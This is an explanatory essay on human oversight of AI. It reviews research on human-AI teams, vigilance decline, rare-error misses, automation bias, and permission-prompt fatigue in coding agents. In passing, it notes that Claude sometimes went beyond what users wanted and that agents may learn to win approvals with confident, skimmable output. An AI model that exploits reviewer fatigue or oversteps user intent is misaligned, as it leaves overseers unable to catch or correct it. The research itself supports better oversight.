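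Gemini often left people very little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks. The method was meant to hand the uncertain parts to people, but they mostly looked over answers Gemini had already filled in.

Bad suggestions explain part of the damage. Shi and colleagues let the models search the web when measuring the models' own accuracy on factual and cultural questions, but the versions that helped the raters could not search. On one set of factual questions, the raters' accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions. But on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised the raters' accuracy by more than 30 points.

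### Why automatic selection gained so little

A team could avoid this problem by collecting the person's and the AI's answers separately and letting a program choose between them. The selection rules Shi and colleagues tried gained nothing on average. Some beat the AI across the whole test set, but only by about one of the 12 or 13 points available.

The rules mostly relied on confidence, which was a poor guide. When a question that Sonnet answered correctly was compared with one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the correct one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The equivalent figure for the three raters, based on how much they agreed, was 64%. One rule chose the human answer on 83 more questions than a simpler rule did, which corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors but introduced 16 new ones.

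Confidence can't settle a disagreement between people and an AI when both are equally sure. Shi and colleagues asked each model every question five times and used agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. On some questions about whether a household robot should carry out an unsafe task, all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong and all three human raters were right. The rule for choosing between the human and AI answers broke such ties in the AI's favour, so it discarded 39 correct human answers.

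The robot questions also show why a combination can look better than it is. On the tasks that specified the objects and actions, the raters and Sonnet disagreed 66 times.

- The raters rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and rightly accepted one safe task that it refused.
- Sonnet rightly accepted 15 safe tasks that the raters refused, and rightly refused two unsafe tasks that they accepted.

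Refusing whenever either the raters or Sonnet refused would have settled 50 of the 66 cases correctly. Sonnet alone was right on 17 and the raters alone on 49, so most of the apparent benefit of combining them would come from the raters.

Shi and colleagues also tried choosing by subject. They gave a language model rules based on where people had outperformed AI in the May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues. Under these rules, for instance, people were considered good at noticing emotional manipulation and AI better at auditing long technical records. On the new questions, this method scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Where people have the advantage seems to depend on the task, so a team may have to find out again for each new one.

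People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions in Xu and colleagues' study, compared with 12.7% in the later study, so human answers had fewer chances to correct the AI's mistakes. The combined systems in the May study used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of questions. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

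On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was similarly uneven, at 17 percentage points where the AI was right and five, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

Splitting questions into parts did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People then answered the smaller questions without considering that possibility.

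### Doctors and lawyers

Paid raters may not know enough to correct an AI, so it is important to test professionals too. The best-known medical trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

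Later studies have found larger benefits, mostly for people with less experience. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The larger benefits for less-experienced people fit the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people gained most from an AI that was better than they were. Specialists have less to learn from the AI and are the most likely to catch its mistakes, but these results don't show that they did better with it than alone.

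How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on doctors reading radiology cases. It found large differences between formats, though the gains in accuracy from a plain answer (5 points) and a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions may also affect the results. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes a study in which ChatGPT made a first diagnosis and doctors then gave a second opinion. These teams did better than either doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone.

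Kahn reports that in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, lawyers scored 69% on legal research and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. The lawyers could use their normal digital search tools. But the test didn't include lawyers working with the AI tools, so it can't show whether a law firm should have its lawyers check AI drafts, as one large firm Kahn describes now does.

Kahn also describes an experiment with advertisements for beauty products that goes against the hopeful result for creative tasks. Advertisements made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks, while those made by human experts and then edited by AI did worse than the experts' unedited work. The experiment did not include advertisements made by AI and then edited by experts.

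### A clear gain in an inventory game

In at least one recent experiment, the human-AI team clearly won. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game based on real sales data. In each period, a player decides how much stock to order without knowing how much customers will buy. The player loses sales by ordering too little and pays for storage by ordering too much. Deliveries may arrive late or not at all.

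All the players received recommendations. In one version of the game, these came from a standard ordering formula. In another, a language model adjusted the formula's output and explained its reasoning, and the player then chose the order. On a standardised measure of profit, players with the formula scored 0.466, the language model using the formula without a player scored 0.482, and players advised by the language model scored 0.534. The differences were statistically significant in a test that Baek and colleagues had registered in advance.

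The team's members had different strengths. The formula was good at arithmetic but assumed that demand would continue as before. The language model detected changes in demand and had relevant background information, for example that swimwear sells in summer. People stepped in when the language model missed something, such as an order lost in transit. The players could also see how much had sold after each period, a kind of feedback that most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis lacked.

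Involving a person did not by itself improve the score. In a third version, the language model placed the orders and the player could only give it general guidance every four periods. This version scored 0.464, no better than the model without guidance.

The average could rise without anyone benefiting from the collaboration, because weak players might just copy the AI and strong players might ignore it. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest share of players who must have done better than both the AI and their own unaided selves. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the AI alone never earns more than $100, 20% of people would earn more than $100 without it, and 70% do so with it. Then at least 50% of people must have passed $100 because of the collaboration, beating both the AI and what they would have earned alone. In the real game, the minimum was between 30% and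 60%, depending on which product the players were ordering.

This is strong evidence that synergy is possible, but it comes from only three products and one class. The players also had the formula to help them when they were counted as unaided.

### How far the results carry over

Laboratory experiments probably understate, in some respects, how well people can do. Shi and colleagues paid raters $15 for a session of about an hour, and the raters had no special training in spotting deceptive AI. Xu and colleagues gave lay people graduate-level science questions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. An expert who has worked with the same system for a year might do much better, although the trial with 50 doctors gives reason not to assume so.

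The choice of questions, by contrast, probably makes people's potential contribution look larger than it would be in ordinary work that AI already does well. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, and accepted a set of questions only if the AI they used for screening scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the AI scored 95.8%, so even a perfect human partner could have added only 4.2 points. The 12.7 points that people could have added to Sonnet's score therefore apply to tasks on which AI is still weak.

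Researchers can also measure synergy only on tasks that the person and the AI can each do alone, which leaves out much of what doctors do. In the trial with 50 doctors, somebody had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. The AI could then make a diagnosis without the doctor, but it could not have produced the case notes by itself. A trial that began when the patient arrived might find that neither the doctor nor the AI could do the whole job alone.

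Most of these experiments also count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy can still be worth keeping if they prevent rare but terrible errors. The results on Shi and colleagues' robot questions give some reason to worry about such errors. With help, the raters became better at approving safe plans, but their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

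Few experiments follow teams through months of routine work, as a large Swedish trial of mammography screening did. The typical participant in the 2024 meta-analysis saw about 30 cases. An AI as accurate as the one in the hotel and bird experiment would get about eight of them wrong, so a participant would come across a mistake every few minutes. A radiologist checking good software might go through hundreds of scans before coming across a mistake.

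## How attention fails over long periods of checking

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force's airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they had been on watch, even though they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate. The RAF wanted to know why. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate, and he soon moved the work into a laboratory.

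Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and to report the occasional double step. The pointer took about 12 double steps per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. If the pointer moves once a second, that is one step in every 150.

Mackworth reported in 1948 that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Researchers later found the same pattern in many experiments with other tasks. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the eventual loss happens within the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

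Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from this research, but it describes an average. Few individuals follow the smooth curve that fits a whole group (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). People also miss more signals when events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of the events. A person who approves an AI's actions one by one may therefore catch fewer bad ones if the AI starts to work faster.

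### Tiredness, boredom or a stricter standard

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One theory is that watching closely is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. Some experiments support this, finding a steeper decline when the task is more demanding or the observer has slept badly.

Another theory is that the work is too easy, so people get bored, carry on mechanically and start thinking about other things. There is also evidence for this theory. Observers report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on, and in some experiments they do better when the task becomes more varied or they have a second task. One study found that performance declined on easy and hard versions of a task but not on one of medium difficulty, although later studies have not always repeated that result.

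Some newer theories hold that observers still have as much attention as they started with, but direct less of it to a task that rarely rewards them. This would explain why offering a reward improves performance, though only briefly.

A third possibility is that people see as well as ever but become more reluctant to report a signal. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such tasks, can distinguish this from a real loss of ability. It uses both the hit rate H, which is the share of signals a person reports, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of other events the person mistakes for signals. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

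d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose that an observer starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and an hour later has only 60% hits. If false alarms have dropped to 3%, d′ is still about 2.1, so the observer can distinguish signals as well as before but now wants more evidence before reporting one. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has fallen to about 1.5, and the observer has become worse at the task.

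In many experiments, false alarms fall along with hits, which suggests that people apply a stricter standard before reporting a signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decline in detection to this stricter standard and finds a loss of sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals and a fast pace. Some recent studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard and momentary lapses of attention both contribute.

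When people learn that signals are rare, it makes sense for them to require stronger evidence before reporting one, provided that a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. They should not do this when a miss is much more harmful, such as failing to detect a submarine.

### A million mammograms

Some critics, notably the psychologist Peter Hancock, argue that laboratory experiments create the vigilance decrement by making people do a pointless task for a long time. Breast screening is a good test of this claim because the people who read the mammograms are experts and their decisions affect patients.

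Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from over a million women in England. They found no significant fall in cancer detection over up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women whom the experts called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. The average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

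This is good evidence against a steep decline, but a small one is still possible. The best estimate is that the odds of detecting a cancer fall by 0.2% with every five cases. That compounds to about 4% over 100 cases, close to the 5% fall in detection that an earlier Norwegian study found over the same number of cases. Given the statistical uncertainty, the change over 200 cases could be anything from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

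Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think both groups of experts became more reluctant to call women back. The English experts may have missed few extra cancers this way because they had been calling back many women with only slight signs of disease.

Radiologists also work under much better conditions than Mackworth's observers did. A double step of the pointer is over in a moment, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and the reader decides when to rest. People who check AI systems may be in either position. Those who review past decisions at their own pace are more like radiologists, while those on the loop, watching a live system that could go wrong at any moment, are more like Mackworth's observers.

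### Rare errors are easier to miss

A checker may miss a lot from the start, even if their performance never declines. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. WBUR (2011) gives an example from the work of visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain weapons, a typical searcher misses about four of the 20. If the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

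Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so that half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

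The effect can also apply to one rare kind of target among more common ones. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A person who is good at catching an AI's usual mistakes may therefore miss an unusual one.

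People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before they report one. Their minds may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, knowing how rare the T was did little to improve predictions of people's performance that already accounted for mind wandering.

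That would mean boredom largely explains the low-prevalence effect, but like Dewis and colleagues, I am cautious about drawing that conclusion.

On displays without a T, people's minds did not clearly wander more when targets were rare. Boredom should have been easiest to see on these displays, which made up 90% of the rare-target condition.

As an AI system improves, the person checking it is likely to catch a smaller share of its errors, but this doesn't make the better AI more dangerous overall. With the miss rates in Wolfe's example, a person checking 1,000 cases would catch 400 errors and miss 100 if the AI were wrong on 500 of them. If the AI were wrong on only 20, the same amount of checking would catch 11 or 12 errors and miss eight or nine. Experiments in which the AI is wrong a third of the time probably overstate how well people would check a system that rarely fails.

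### The permission-prompt study

Software developers now do this kind of checking every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, but in manual mode it does so only with the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

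Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

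The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some commands were harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

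Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, expected danger to be rare or trusted Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how often they stopped safe commands, so we can't calculate d′ to tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to say no.

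In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The low rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe, and people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage when a request concerns what they want done and comes at a natural stopping point.

Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so without the classifier there would often be no check at all.

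There are good reasons not to generalise too far from the experiment. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from showing that users can safely leave it to work alone. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

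The classifier makes mistakes too. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. It conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This seems sensible because such changes are few and important, but the experiment did not test whether people catch more errors in them.

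### How more checking can reduce safety

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program called a guard scores each of an AI agent's actions for risk, then either lets the action go ahead or refers it to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

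r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has reviewed so far, and capacity is the number they can review before they begin to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every problem up to the 25th action. The probability of catching a problem then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th action and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

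Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a coding agent and varied how many the guard referred.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that refers too few actions to the reviewer lets dangerous ones through itself, but one that refers too many tires the reviewer out before many of the dangerous ones arrive. At a capacity of 25, the best policy lets through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the reviewer sees everything.

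Referring fewer actions helps only if the guard can recognise safe actions and withhold mostly those from review, since checking them uses up the reviewer's attention without catching anything dangerous. In this model, withholding actions at random would do no good on average, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while a dangerous action that nobody reviews always gets through.

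Turan states that this is a simulation and that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured. The simulation also starts generously, with a fresh reviewer who catches every dangerous action, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. An organisation therefore shouldn't set its policy at 64%, but it should check whether its reviewers still catch errors at the end of the queue.

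### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's results led to a recommendation that people shouldn't keep watch for more than half an hour at a time. European rules still limit airport screeners to about 20 to 30 minutes of looking at X-ray images without a break. In most laboratory studies, breaks restore some of the lost vigilance.

The evidence that attention fails over long periods is weaker in real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which some screeners worked for 20 minutes and others worked for up to 60 but could stop when they liked. Both groups detected simulated threats equally well. In *Take a break*, a study of radiologists in two-hour reading sessions, a break reduced fatigue but did not significantly change accuracy. After a break, the English mammogram readers called back more women who turned out not to have cancer, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend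 letting experts choose when to stop.

Rotating people between tasks shortens each watch, so it should help mainly where the length of the watch is the problem. The English screening programme tested a related idea by having two experts read each batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that one expert started with the cases the other read last. This did not improve cancer detection, which is what we would expect if readers don't get much worse over a batch.

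Neither remedy changes how rare errors are. Even if breaks had kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were at the start, the testers would have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### Planted errors

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help much either. Wolfe thinks searchers have little voluntary control over the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have tried making searchers wait before answering, showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at, and splitting the image in half, but none of these removed the effect. Adding a second searcher may not help, because the two often miss the same targets.

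Planting extra targets is more promising. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version in which students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

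However, when every planted target was a T, students became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. A company that plants faulty database commands might therefore make its reviewers better at catching those commands, but not at noticing when an agent has sent a password to the wrong place.

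Planting cases can also make people readier to report everything. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planting with having two people read every image, keeping each reader's total workload the same. In their experiment with simulated tumours, planted cases increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. More false alarms may be acceptable for permission prompts, where each one usually delays a developer briefly, but in screening a false alarm sends a healthy woman for more tests.

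Planting errors shows how often reviewers catch them, even where it doesn't improve detection. An approval log can show that a reviewer accepted 97% of requests, but not how many bad requests got through, which Anthropic learned only by planting some.

### Fewer requests

Showing a reviewer fewer requests reduces fatigue and makes dangerous requests less rare, provided that the requests removed are mostly harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter passes on nine of those along with 50 harmless ones. The reviewer now reads 59 requests instead of 1,000, and 15% of them are dangerous instead of 1%. Someone who would have stopped 14% of the dangerous requests in the full set needs to stop only 16% of those that remain to do equally well. Because rarity affects detection so strongly, most people could probably do better than that.

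The tenth dangerous request goes ahead without anyone seeing it, so somebody still has to check a sample of what the filter lets through. Almost all of these cases will again be harmless, but the reviewer can check them later, in small batches with some planted errors mixed in.

Asking people to approve plans instead of individual commands would also reduce the number of requests. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because the dangerous commands were planted only in permission prompts.

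## Why people accept wrong machine advice

In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions missed errors that unaided raters caught, although the task did not require waiting hours for a rare signal. Someone who is fresh and paying attention can still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on machine advice, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. A radiologist who orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it makes an error of commission. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission.

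Automation complacency is a related problem in which people check a system less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both problems and explained them in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency differs from a vigilance decrement because the person has turned to something else, sometimes for good reasons, rather than trying to watch and failing.

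### When checking stops seeming worthwhile

Suppose a programmer needs two minutes to check a piece of an AI's code. The check finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes two hours to repair. Checking saves time on average if

p × 0.5 × 120 minutes > 2 minutes

where p is the probability that the code is wrong. The check is therefore worthwhile if the AI makes a mistake more than once in 30 tasks. At one mistake in ten, two minutes of checking saves six minutes of repairs. At one in 100, it saves 36 seconds, and the programmer may sensibly stop.

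Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* before running a larger experiment. One user had stopped checking the AI's work after deciding that it was doing a good job. Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake.

This reasoning can fail because p comes from past experience. A software update or a new group of patients can make an AI less accurate without anyone telling the person who uses it. The person who saves two minutes by skipping a check may also not be the one harmed by an error. In radiology, for example, most of the harm falls on the patient.

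People who do check the machine's answer may still go wrong, because it influences what they look for. A doctor who has just read that a heart sound is abnormal will listen for a murmur, and may then hear one in a faint noise they would otherwise have ignored. Psychologists call this anchoring. Trying harder may not prevent it, since the doctor may just listen harder for the murmur.

### Forty heart sounds

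Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants the AI had scored 96% in earlier tests, but they had actually scripted its answers. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken.

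The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly over the four blocks. So tiredness or harder recordings in the later blocks are unlikely to explain the drop.

From the second block on, participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than their unaided first answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

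Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

It was reasonable to trust the AI at first. A doctor who is right 75% of the time and believes the 96% figure should expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements, if the doctor's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated. But the participants kept trusting the AI for too long. On average, their trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own judgement began to fall before trust in the AI did, although their judgement had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants questioned themselves instead of the AI.

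A real malfunction would rarely make an AI wrong every time, and a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice. But a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, which might reveal that the AI is wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI's wrong answers in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have an advantage over the participants in that trial because they can run an AI's code and see what it does. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave six short tasks each to 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could submit it only after it passed some automatic checks. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

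Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code had a defect that the checks did not detect.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, predictably, since they could not finish without passing the checks. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

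Most of them had made an effort to check. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind.

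In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, participants had to ask what could be wrong with the code, and not doing so was their most common failure. In 23 cases, they made only general checks. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

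More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. The tasks were also artificial, and one participant admitted trying less hard because little was at stake.

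### Whether using AI erodes skill

If skilled people are better at catching an AI's mistakes, it matters whether working with AI makes them less skilled. Bainbridge predicted that it would. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known medical evidence, from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, they switched it on for some days and off for others.

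Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before this change and the three months after it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers suggest that doctors who become used to the AI grow "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. But the centres also became busier during the study. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which allowed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded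 differences. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient needed the examination.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were busier. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that doctors in earlier randomised trials may have done worse on the days without AI, which would explain some of the gain in detection of about eight percentage points that those trials found.

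Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so a lapse of attention is more plausible than a real loss of ability. To rule out other causes of change over time, the researchers themselves argue that such experienced doctors' abilities would be unlikely to change much in that period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, that doctors found per colonoscopy did not fall.

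A three-year study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced maintained a higher detection rate without it, and weaker doctors showed no significant change. This study was also observational, so it can't settle the question. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI.

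### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct advice from machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse".

Both mistakes occurred in the heart-sound trial. In the first block, the AI was right on nine out of ten recordings but participants scored only 81%, so they must have rejected, on average, between one and two of its nine right answers. Such disuse was also the more common mistake in Berger and colleagues' data.

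Sometimes people have a good reason to distrust the advice. Mahdavi (2026) found that cardiologists often rejected an AI tool's recommendations, though some did this much more than others. The main reason they gave was that the tool could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses.

A warning to be more careful can backfire, because people who reject more of an AI's wrong advice may also reject more of its right advice. Suppose an AI is right on 90 scans out of 100. A radiologist overrules five of its ten wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and so reads 90.5 scans correctly on average. After a warning about automation bias, the radiologist overrules seven of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones, and so reads only 88 scans correctly. To raise overall accuracy reliably, a remedy has to help people tell good advice from bad.

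### How the design of agents weakens oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put much of the blame on how companies build AI agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, then asks the user to approve its next step. The user wants the task finished but also has to guard against harm. They argue that overseeing an agent makes the user worse at overseeing it, because over time the user loses practice at the work and understands less of what the agent is doing.

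Training could make people more likely to accept an agent's wrong advice. A developer may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version to win more approvals. If many users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more of it, even if nobody intends this, and users will then have even less reason to look closely.

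Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while events are unfolding. They also question whether better explanations will solve the problem, because users rarely read them in detail and can be misled by them. Finally, they doubt that training AI on human preferences will remove the need for oversight, because the training relies on the same human judgement that is getting weaker.

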